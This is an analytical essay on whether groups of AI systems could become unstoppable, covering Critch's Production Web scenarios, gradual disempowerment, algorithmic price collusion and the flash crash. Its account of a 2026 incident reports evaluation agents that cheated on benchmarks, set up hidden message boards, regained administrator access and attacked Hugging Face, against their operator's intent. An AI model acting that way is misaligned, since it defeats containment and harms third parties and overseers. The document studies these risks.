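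If these safeguards worked, people could still stop the collection, so it would not be prepotent however capable it became. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a collection may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one mind. But they acknowledge that the market is valuable only if it affects the outside world, and that every channel for doing so is a possible escape route. Powerful people, or the patchwork itself, might also take over the central controls. Many of the proposed measures are not yet fully developed.

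Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, take up the proposal and describe a "governance graph" that sets out which agents may act, what overseers can observe and what penalties apply. They worry that agents that behave well alone may learn to collude, which auditing each agent separately would not detect. Both proposals require somebody with authority over the whole market. They would be least effective against a patchwork that formed outside any such market, across many companies and countries, where uncoordinated development is most likely.

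### What corporations show about collective intelligence

People sometimes argue that superintelligent collections already exist. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* describes the view that corporations are a kind of misaligned superintelligence, because they outperform individuals on many cognitive tasks and pursue profits rather than humanity's goals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, rejects this view in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He argues that corporations are superhuman only at tasks that many people can work on in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go match in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion. Corporations also think no faster than their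 members, since adding people doesn't speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

Yudkowsky adds that corporations are not "instrumentally efficient", which means that an outsider can often see a better strategy than the one the corporation is following. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains the idea with a chess program so strong that a human could never find a better move. If the program makes a move that looks like a mistake, the observer should conclude that the move is better than it seems, but should not assume the same about a company's strange decision.

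This is a good argument against assuming that a large collection must be superintelligent, but it is weaker for collections of AI systems, because several of the limits Yudkowsky describes come from the members being human. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI agents can exchange information much faster than people, may be copies of the same model, and could all report directly to one coordinator. The agents could also think faster than people do. Some tasks would still be hard to divide, but a collection could give those to its best single model.

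Yudkowsky also concedes to the sceptic that corporations have general intelligence, which they get from the people in them. They are therefore not examples of powerful collections without general intelligence, even though they are not superintelligent.

### Collections without general problem-solving ability

One way to test whether a collection of systems has general intelligence is to give it a problem it has never faced. Suppose people cut off its supply of a metal it needs. A patchwork AGI would look for a substitute, or develop an agent that could find one. A collection without general problem-solving ability would continue as before until the metal ran out. If human employees found the substitute, the general intelligence would belong to them rather than to the collection.

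A prepotent collection that passed this test would show that prepotence doesn't require a single system. If it worked like a market, it might also show that prepotence doesn't require an agent. But it would not show that prepotence can occur without general intelligence. Comprehensive AI services, collective superintelligence and patchwork AGI all have this limitation. To support the full claim, a collection would have to transform the planet unstoppably but be unable to solve unfamiliar problems.

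The automatic retaliation systems in "Flash War" come closest, since even together they can only detect attacks and launch weapons. *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes a slower hypothetical example, an economy of automated corporations that resembles a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons, conquer territory and mine more resources. Whether this economy could remain narrow is less clear. Mining and building can be routine, but doing them worldwide means coping with exhausted mines, broken machines and, under the unanimity clause, the opposition of every living person. The more of these problems the economy could solve, the stronger the case for calling it AGI. Collections without general intelligence are therefore most likely to be prepotent when they never have to adapt, either because they act before people can respond or because their effects continue after people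 switch them off.

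## How competition could make an automated economy unstoppable

Critch and Krueger argue that an economy of automated corporations could become prepotent because people would lose the bargaining power that their work gives them. Idealistic founders might begin by setting up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Other autonomous corporations could then take up mining, oil drilling and forestry, selling raw materials to the first ones. Eventually a group of these corporations might be able to sustain and expand an economy without human workers. Until then, people can influence the corporations by refusing to work for them or trade with them, but afterwards the corporations would lose nothing by ignoring the refusal.

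Critch and Krueger think the threat to human survival comes from what a self-sufficient machine economy would consume and discharge, not from mass unemployment itself. By their human fragility argument, such an economy would probably make the Earth deadly to people unless the leading corporations coordinated to provide something like welfare payments and environmental protection. The corporations would need a reason to do this other than people's economic output, since people would no longer have any to offer.

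However, a government with no bargaining power over a company can still tax it, seize its factories or cut its power lines. An economy that no longer needed people would therefore become prepotent only if people also lost the ability to control it by law or by force. ARCHES does not describe how that would happen, but Critch's later stories do.

### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

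Critch illustrates a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people in front choose the route, but different people can be in front at different times. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member to leave the group. Critch thinks the same may be true of some dangers from AI. Shutting down or redesigning one company's system might not avert them, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete.

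A robust process usually has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from its course, as a thermostat does for temperature. Competition can play this role in an economy. Companies that produce slowly lose business to faster ones, whoever runs them, so one can predict that a job will be automated without knowing which company will do it first.

Competitive processes can also be useful. Critch supports a proposal for a market in which regulators would compete to find solutions to AI risks, and he notes that competition over safety standards has sometimes led to races to the top or the middle. Whether people lose control therefore depends on what companies have to do to win as well as on competitive pressure.

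### The Production Web

The main example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is Critch's story of the Production Web. It begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies use it to build management assistants, which analyse a company's cash flow, workflows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software direct their staff and even resolve some conflicts among them. Companies that don't adopt the software fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry.

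The most automated companies can negotiate faster, and they increasingly trade with one another. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs no input from companies outside it. One company in the web develops an assistant that can do software engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers receive generous retirement packages.

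The companies then find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the records they need to track them. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that regulators struggle to show in court that the companies have harmed anybody. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everybody is certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are too widespread, heavily defended and important to people's basic needs for anybody to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

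The web would meet the impact criterion once its mines, factories and buildings had altered the Earth as much as humanity has. Critch does not say how much the web has changed the planet at each stage, but it would probably reach that point some time after robots replaced the workers, and certainly by the time oxygen ran short.

The web meets the unstoppability criterion only when its facilities have defences that could hold out against everybody at once. When the last indispensable worker retires, people can no longer halt the web by going on strike, but they could still agree to seize the factories or cut off their electricity. The switch to digital currencies makes the web harder to understand but no harder to disconnect. A shutdown would be terrible because people rely on the web for basic needs, but they would have accepted that by unanimously agreeing to it. In this version, Critch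 does not explain why software that had learned productive business practices would build defences that strong, or why governments would let it.

### What the variants change

Critch retells the story three times to show that the outcome does not depend on who takes each step.

| Version | What happens differently | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | The original story | Competition favours faster, more automated companies until people can't stop them |
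| Engineering first | Companies automate programmers' jobs first, and managers' jobs later | The same companies end up fully automated |
| Banks adapt | Banks automate to keep up, regulators demand more detailed reports, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose influence | Governments still fail to control the companies |
| Flash economy | Automated organisations trade in a new digital currency, and events take months rather than years | People realise too late that they have lost control |

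Critch wrote all four versions from the same basic assumptions, so their similar endings are not independent evidence that the outcome is likely. They show that he attributes the outcome to competitive pressure, so a critic of the story should dispute that pressure rather than the order in which jobs disappear.

In the version where banks adapt, some people ask their governments to shut the web down. The governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. This could plausibly prevent a shutdown, but it does not make the web unstoppable in the sense that prepotence requires. If everybody agreed to the shutdown, no people would defend the companies, and the governments would have only the machines to fight.

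The flash economy scenario best explains where the defences come from. A fictional company releases free software that lets automated organisations make deals in its currency. Within five months, these organisations have arrangements with almost every major company. They then build free solar-powered houses, at first about 10,000 a day, and give cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise support regulation. Early in the second year, one organisation arranges for all the nuclear powers to disarm, after armed drones have visited some of their leaders. Three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each fortifies its territory in case the others attack, and these defences would also keep people out.

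In this version, people most plausibly lose control at disarmament, because it removes the most destructive weapons they might have used against the factories. The impact criterion would be met soon afterwards, as the factories spread.

In the story, each factory takes about six hours to assemble and gives rise to five more every day until it runs out of resources. If none shut down, the number would grow sixfold each day, and after eleven days a single factory would have become

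$$6^{11} \approx 363 \text{ million}$$

That is more than two for every square kilometre of land. In Critch's scenario, the expansion takes months, so shortages of materials, energy or transport must slow it greatly. This delay gives people more time to attack factories that do not yet have strong defences.

### What the companies need to be able to do

All four versions assume a great deal of general capability. The companies' software manages people, negotiates contracts and writes other software, while their robots can do nearly any physical work. In the flash economy, the organisations can also model human institutions very reliably, infer private information and run their own AI research. No single program has to do all of this, but the whole web could surely find a substitute for a scarce metal, so it would probably count as a patchwork AGI. The story therefore supports the claim that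 prepotent AI need not be a single system, but not that it can lack general intelligence.

It also only partly supports the claim about agency. Critch loosely describes each company's objective as maximising production in its industry, so the parts of the web behave much like agents, although the web as a whole has no plan.

Some of the abilities needed for the first steps already exist. METR found that AI can complete long software tasks, which makes the engineering-first version look closer to current technology than the original. The later steps require robots that can replace miners, builders and repair crews. The AI Index reports that robots still fail at most household tasks, which suggests that such robots are far off, although homes are less predictable than factories. A company could let AI write all its code and still depend on people to build and repair the data centres that the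 AI runs on. The proportion of companies that use AI is therefore a poor measure of how close the world is to a production web. A better measure would be the number of essential jobs that would go undone if everybody stopped working.

### How quickly human-run firms could lose ground

A simple model shows how much depends on the size of the competitive advantage. Let $H$ be the output of human-run firms and $A$ the output of automated firms, and suppose that the growth rate of automated firms is higher by $g$ a year. Then

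$$\frac{A(t)}{H(t)} = \frac{A_0}{H_0}\,e^{gt}$$

If human-run firms start with 90% of total output, this ratio is 1/9. When their share has fallen to 10%, it is 9, which is 81 times as large. The time this takes is

$$t = \frac{\ln 81}{g} \approx \frac{4.39}{g}$$

With an advantage of 0.05, or about five percentage points a year, the change takes about 88 years, which gives several generations time to write new laws. With an advantage of 0.5, it takes about nine years, and human-run firms lose their majority after a little more than four. The change might then be complete before a government finishes its first serious attempt at writing such laws.

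The two groups are separate in the model, but a human-run firm can also automate, which would speed up the change. The model also leaves out taxes, regulation and shortages that could reduce $g$, as well as who owns the firms and who buys what they make. Human-run firms might keep growing even as their share shrank.

Most importantly, human control depends on whether the automated firms still need something that only people can supply, just as strikers' leverage depends on whether their employer needs their labor. A share of output does not measure this.

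### Whether the companies would still serve their shareholders

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the main objection to the Production Web in the comments on Critch's post. Competition explains why companies produce and invest a lot, he wrote, but not what happens to the proceeds. An AI that served its company's shareholders would automate just as fully and trade with the same partners, but it would also give the shareholders real benefits when they asked. If food and oxygen became scarce, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. Christiano concluded that the AI in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense of not doing what its own users want. If so, the best way to prevent the disaster is to solve that problem.

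Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that small errors compound. He compared a system that is perfectly aligned with one that is very nearly so:

$$1^{1{,}000{,}000} = 1, \qquad 0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 3.7\times10^{-44}$$

This comparison assumes that nobody corrects the errors. If a board checked its AI after every thousand decisions and fixed any errors, the figure would never fall below about 0.90.

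Critch expects boards to give up their checks on automated chief executives. In his account, the executive at first meets regularly with the board to make sure it is doing what the members want. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to go ahead without them, even if it warns that the members will like the results less. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree on restraint. Critch points to competition law as one obstacle. Companies may also find it easier to agree on simple aims, such as higher production, than on complicated ones, such as protecting human values.

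Christiano replied that it is a textbook case of misalignment when an AI keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants. This part of the dispute is largely about what "misalignment" means. The more important disagreement is about how much a company gains by neglecting human values.

Christiano thinks the gain is tiny. He imagines a world in which people save 99% of their income on average and one person saves only 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimates, this person's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the fall is even smaller, since the share is multiplied by

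$$10{,}000^{-(1-95/99)} \approx 0.69$$

In the growth model, this makes $g$ only about 4% of the faster group's growth rate. Before the people who saved 95% fell from nine-tenths of all wealth to one-tenth, the wealth of those who saved 99% would have to grow about $10^{47}$-fold, which is impossible for any economy on Earth.

But keeping people in control takes time as well as a little more spending on human welfare. Waiting for somebody's approval could make a fast system many times slower, as in Gwern's economic argument against tool AI. Critch's boards are trying to avoid this delay, which could make $g$ large. A company could reduce the delay by consulting people only about the most important decisions, but it would then need a reliable way to identify them.

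Critch also describes two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a faction forms that cares more about efficiency, and its automated companies give that culture an advantage. The other culture copies the faction's methods to keep up, and each change is too small to alarm the leaders on either side. Eventually the efficiency-minded factions in both cultures cooperate so well that they overwhelm both cultures. Christiano asked why they would cooperate. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese rival would do worse than one that charged for them, so competition should eliminate the generous companies. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained by it. Christiano's argument is stronger, because Critch's reply explains why companies would make deals but not why they would act together against everyone else.

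If Critch is right about the boards, their failure to bargain explains why people do nothing during the years when they could still stop the companies. That failure can't make the economy prepotent, because the unanimity clause assumes that everybody has already agreed.

### Whether aligned AI could negotiate restraint

If each AI served its own users well, these systems might solve the bargaining problem for them. One participant in the discussion suggested that people could ask the systems to design better ways to cooperate. Each system would have a reason to adopt the design if it estimated even a small chance that the others would too.

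Carl Shulman, who also took part, expected governments to intervene because trustworthy AI advisers would warn national leaders that uncontrolled competition would probably kill them and everyone else. A few governments have legal authority over the main companies and enough force to impose a slowdown, and Shulman thought fear of death would motivate them much more than climate change does. He acknowledged that the United States and China might still take enormous risks, and that the situation would change if AI let small countries or companies match the great powers. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that such a race between cultures would cause human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

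A contributor to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, who helped develop the closely related idea of gradual disempowerment, doubts that perfectly loyal AI representatives could always solve such problems, but is not certain. The answer depends on whether collective action becomes easier or harder when everybody gets smarter together. If several small states in an arms race each had an AI diplomat with general intelligence, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. Or they might compete to be the first to make an irreversible threat, while the less sophisticated ones rejected any complicated treaty for fear it would eventually leave their states powerless.

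Climate change gives some support to the pessimistic answer, because clear scientific warnings have not led to sufficient action. But advanced AI might let negotiators verify one another's intentions easily, which climate negotiators can't do. Timing is another difficulty, since AI advisers able to protect most people's political influence might not arrive until other AI could take that influence away.

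### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a broader version of the same worry, arguing that people could permanently lose influence over society even without a sudden leap in AI's ability. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes how this would happen. In the economy, AI would replace people as workers and decision-makers. AI-generated material would flood the culture and could exploit people's psychological weaknesses. In politics, the state might become an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with no working means of democratic participation.

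In the Production Web, people lose control of companies but could in principle still use the state against them. Kulveit and colleagues help explain why that might fail: the same process makes the state less dependent on its citizens. However, "effectively irreversible" disempowerment need not be prepotent. If people could regain control by acting together but had become too divided, distracted or dependent to do so, the process would not meet the unstoppability criterion, even if it proved permanent.

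People who lost their jobs might still keep their influence if they owned shares in the automated companies, or if governments taxed the companies and distributed the money. Those who expect people to lose influence reply that it may be hard to hold a share of everything in a rapidly changing economy. Ownership also protects people only while courts and police enforce it, so this solution depends on the political domain, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken.

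*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a rough guess that these risks are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might give them more effective control over their circumstances. This is a strong argument about whether such a future would be good, but it does not affect whether the AI would be prepotent, because people might be unable to stop even an economy that cared for everybody.

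### Damage that accumulates

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual "decisive" view, in which very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative view, many smaller harms from AI weaken society's ability to recover, until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have ruined public debate, and criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People might manage any one of these problems, but each makes the others worse. She compares the process to the greenhouse effect, in which each emission seems minor.

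The economy in Critch's story becomes stronger as people lose control of it, whereas the society in Kasirzadeh's weakens until it collapses. Her account requires the least general capability of the three, since fake videos, surveillance and automated attacks can all come from separate, specialised systems. She says her argument also holds for narrower AI. But her account fits prepotence poorly. People could switch off many of the systems involved, so the irreversible part would be the collapse, and the final shock might have nothing to do with AI. To qualify, the collapse would also have to change the Earth as much as humanity has, and the end of a civilisation might change the planet much less.

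Whether damage accumulates depends on how fast people repair it. Let $R$ be society's resilience, $R_0$ its normal level, $D$ the damage each year and $\rho$ the rate of repair:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \rho\,(R_0 - R) - D$$

Resilience then settles at $R_0 - D/\rho$. If it starts at 100 and AI does 5 points of damage a year, a repair rate of 0.5 keeps it at 90, and a rate of 0.1 lowers it to 50. It falls to zero only if the rate drops to 0.05, perhaps because the damage has also weakened the institutions that do the repairs. For the accumulative hypothesis to hold, the harm must therefore not only continue but also outgrow or disable the response.

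Jedlička makes a similar criticism of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. In their accounts, he argues, feedback only ever makes the danger worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. History suggests that people organise, protest and fight over new technologies, and that their expectations can change events before a technology arrives. A rumour that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI might cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before anyone has built such AI.

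Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries. In her account, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond by watching them even more closely. This supports Jedlička's complaint about the direction of the feedback. He shows that these scenarios are not inevitable, but not that resistance would succeed. A conflict over AI could lead to strict limits on automated companies, or push rival governments to automate their armies faster.

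*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether people could deal with the problems as they emerged. They probably could if they saw the harm while the companies still depended on them. The flash economy is dangerous partly because its harm is not visible. Its organisations hand out houses and food, so governments respond to them more slowly than they would to a pandemic.

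## What groups of interacting AI systems have done so far

The Production Web is fiction, but automated systems have already produced collective effects that nobody designed. Trading programs helped cause a market crash, pricing programs learned to keep prices high, and in July 2026 about 700 AI agents joined an attack that nobody had told them to carry out.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, agents that share a goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, such as in a market. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI improves, because more capable systems communicate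 better. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they arise from the agents' own goals.

Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on the American rule of moving right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another copy on the Indian rule of moving left. Either rule works if everybody follows it, but the two copies miscoordinated and failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. A pair without the special training failed in two.

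Some failures have little to do with the agents' goals. Hammond and colleagues attribute the 2010 flash crash to connections and feedback between trading systems, and don't classify it as miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, prices on American markets plunged and rebounded within minutes. Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe when one institution began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. These futures track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the seller used a program that set its orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

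This rule looks cautious, because the program sells little when the market is quiet. But trading volume also rises when other traders buy contracts and immediately resell them. Suppose that unrelated trading contributes a volume $B$ each minute, and that every contract the program sells changes hands $m$ times within the minute, including the first sale. Total volume $V$ then follows

$$V_{t+1} = B + 0.09\,m\,V_t$$

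If $m$ is 5, volume settles at about $1.8B$. If $m$ is above 11, volume keeps growing, and the program sells ever faster even though the number of people who want to own the contracts hasn't grown. The seller chooses the 9%, but $m$ depends on how everyone else trades. The model is only an illustration, since $m$ would change as the market moved.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that all "fundamental" sellers, those who wanted to reduce their holdings rather than trade back and forth, sold about 80,000 in that time, 13 times as many as in the same period on the three previous days. Fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000, 10 times as many as in that period on those days. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the American futures regulator, said that traders who profit from price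 differences between markets spread the disruption to other markets within minutes (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. In slides for a joint meeting with the futures regulator, the SEC (2010), which regulates American securities markets, also dated the rebound to this pause. FOW dates a second liquidity crisis to about the same time, so the pause didn't end the trouble everywhere at once.

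The selling program ran until 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while the market was rising. It was following the same rule as before, but buyers had returned. The crash therefore came from the interaction between the program, other traders and market conditions, which fits Chilton's remark that there was "no one culprit".

The flash crash meets neither criterion for prepotence. It moved a great deal of money but left the physical world almost unchanged, and a five-second pause in trading was enough to start the recovery. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news moved the market. A pause gives buyers time to notice that prices have fallen too far, so it doesn't help if the fall is justified.

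### Pricing programs that learn to collude

Pricing programs can have a more lasting effect. Economists have worried since about 2015 that independent programs might learn to keep prices above the competitive level, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this by letting programs set rival firms' prices in a simulated market.

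The programs used Q-learning, a method of trial and error. Each one kept a table that estimated the long-run value $Q(s,a)$ of charging price $a$ in situation $s$, where the situation consisted of the prices that the firms had recently charged. After each round, the program updated the entry it had just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

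Here $\pi$ is the profit from the round, $s'$ is the situation that follows, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the program learns, and $\delta$ is the weight it gives to future profit. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimated value and occasionally tried another. The formula has no term for an agreement with the rival, and the programs could not send messages.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. Prices typically settled somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, prices stayed low for a while and then gradually returned to high levels. Economists regard this punishment of price cuts as the mark of true collusion, because high prices alone may mean only that the programs failed to learn the best strategy. Collusion was weaker with three or four firms but still substantial.

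Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, although prices began to rise much earlier. Two hundred thousand rounds would take about 23 years if firms changed their prices once an hour, but less than five months if they changed them every minute.

Collusion also depends on patience. Suppose that each firm earns $\pi_C$ per round while prices are high, $\pi_D$ in a round when it undercuts its rival, and $\pi_N$ once they compete. If undercutting ends the cooperation for good, a firm gains by keeping its price high only if

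$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_D-\pi_C}{\pi_D-\pi_N}$$

With profits of 10, 16 and 6, the threshold is 0.6, so a firm whose $\delta$ is 0.5 will undercut its rival, however patient the rival is. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) similarly finds that differences in patience make high prices harder for language-model agents to sustain. It also notes that earlier studies mostly used identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, so their results may exaggerate the danger in real markets.

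*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes recent work on whether language models collude on prices without being told to. The models can apparently collude by means other than price. Pierucci and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which firms that were run by language models and sold several products divided the market between them without communicating directly. They also cite a 2026 study of shopping assistants, in which online platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the assistants' biases at the customers' expense.

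Automated pricing is common outside the laboratory. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon items, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015. Hammond and colleagues include German petrol stations among their cases of algorithmic collusion. But companies rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so it is hard to tell how much of a high price is due to collusion.

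The punishments can make high prices last because they return prices to a high level after a disturbance, much like the control loop in one of Critch's RAAPs. But high prices last only while companies let the programs set them. A regulator may struggle to intervene, because antitrust law usually targets explicit agreements and these programs make none, and the companies may not want to intervene because they profit. Neither obstacle would remain under the unanimity clause, because the owners could set prices by hand. The effect falls far short of the impact criterion, since it mainly moves money from customers to companies.

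### Conventions among language models

Language models can also settle on a shared rule when none of them is aiming for one. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 agents, each run by the same language model. Each interaction paired two agents at random, and each agent chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. An agent could remember its last five interactions, but nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

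At first, few pairs matched. Then one letter spread until every agent used it. This took about 15 rounds with three of the four models and longer with the oldest. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly. Agents earned points for matching within their pair, so agreement across the whole group was a by-product.

The groups also developed preferences that their members lacked. With only two letters to choose from, agents without memories showed no significant preference, but the groups still tended to settle on one of them. Testing a single agent at the start would have missed this bias, because it came from how agents reacted to experience. After one sequence of two failed matches, an agent chose the letter M 85% of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

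Once a group had agreed on a letter, it kept using it indefinitely. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. With enough of them, the whole group switched, but with fewer it remained mixed. The number needed depended on the model and on which letter the group tended to favour. Theoretical models predict a threshold of 10% to 40% of a population, and one set of experiments with people found a threshold of 25%, which would be six agents out of 24.

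This experiment is the clearest evidence of the four that coordination can arise without design, because the researchers controlled each agent's information and goals. It is the most trivial by the impact criterion, since the agents only chose letters. "Indefinitely" means for as long as the experiment runs. A very stable convention within a group doesn't necessarily make the group hard to switch off.

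### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark of hacking ability, with some safeguards off to measure what the models could do. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

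Some of the tasks were impossible because of unintended flaws in the benchmark. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them set up a message board that others soon found. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their answers.

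The agents organised themselves, with one acting as a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Other agents passed on parts of this work, and 9 of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled had received assignments that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments for the group.

Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have. But the group never found a general way to fool the scoring program, and much of its effort went into evading a check that OpenAI had not implemented. The investigators also warn that they relied heavily on AI to analyse the records, and that the AI's summaries may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

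In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this was closest to collusion, because the agents cooperated when OpenAI wanted them to work separately. The cooperation was partly a result of design, since about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents, though not in this way. Almost all the agents were copies of one general-purpose model, so the incident is weak evidence for a patchwork AGI, whose members would have complementary skills, and no evidence about narrow AI.

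The agents obtained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, but the known damage was limited. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) states that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to hacking benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

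OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company at first failed to contain the agents and later succeeded.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving messages for one another |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an improvised message board, but they let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the compromised service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
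| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board by a different method |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack, and it stops the evaluations |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives, including one version that it had overlooked |

Activity in the attack fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the attack by cutting off access the next day.

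The measures taken in early July closed one channel, but the models still tended to look for another. OpenAI notes that the agents behind the new board came from a model it had trained while an earlier board was in use. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The activity could therefore resume with a new channel and new participants, which is the kind of robustness Critch attributes to a RAAP. The activity ended only when OpenAI also stopped the evaluations and shut down the models.

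The incident still fails both criteria because its effects were tiny compared with humanity's effect on the Earth, and the agents depended on computers that OpenAI controlled. However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents won't form swarms and escape their test environments. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning.

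### Why successful halts count as evidence

The flash crash and the Hugging Face incident are evidence against the idea that groups of AI systems easily become unstoppable. Suppose that, if this idea were true, attempts to halt such groups would succeed only half the time, and that otherwise they would succeed 90% of the time. Two successes, the exchange's pause and OpenAI's shutdown in late July, would then multiply the odds against the idea by

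$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.5^2} \approx 3.2$$

The result changes if OpenAI's measures of 5 July count as a failed attempt. The factor becomes

$$\frac{0.9^2 \times 0.1}{0.5^3} \approx 0.65$$

which slightly favours the idea. But OpenAI did not try to stop the agents for good on 5 July. It repaired a service and restarted the evaluations itself two days later, before its leaders understood that the agents were communicating. This was a failure to recognise the problem, whereas prepotence depends on what people could do if they all agreed to act. The first calculation is therefore the better guide to unstoppability, and the second is a fairer warning about how companies behave in practice.

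Even the first calculation is weak evidence about much larger systems, because someone who fears an automated world economy would also expect people to be able to stop a three-day attack or a twenty-minute crash. Of the four things that could make a system without goals unstoppable, these cases mainly tested speed. Dispersal was a minor obstacle because the trading programs and the agents depended on infrastructure that a single organisation could shut off. Nobody needed either group for food or electricity, and neither is known to have done harm that would keep growing after the group stopped.

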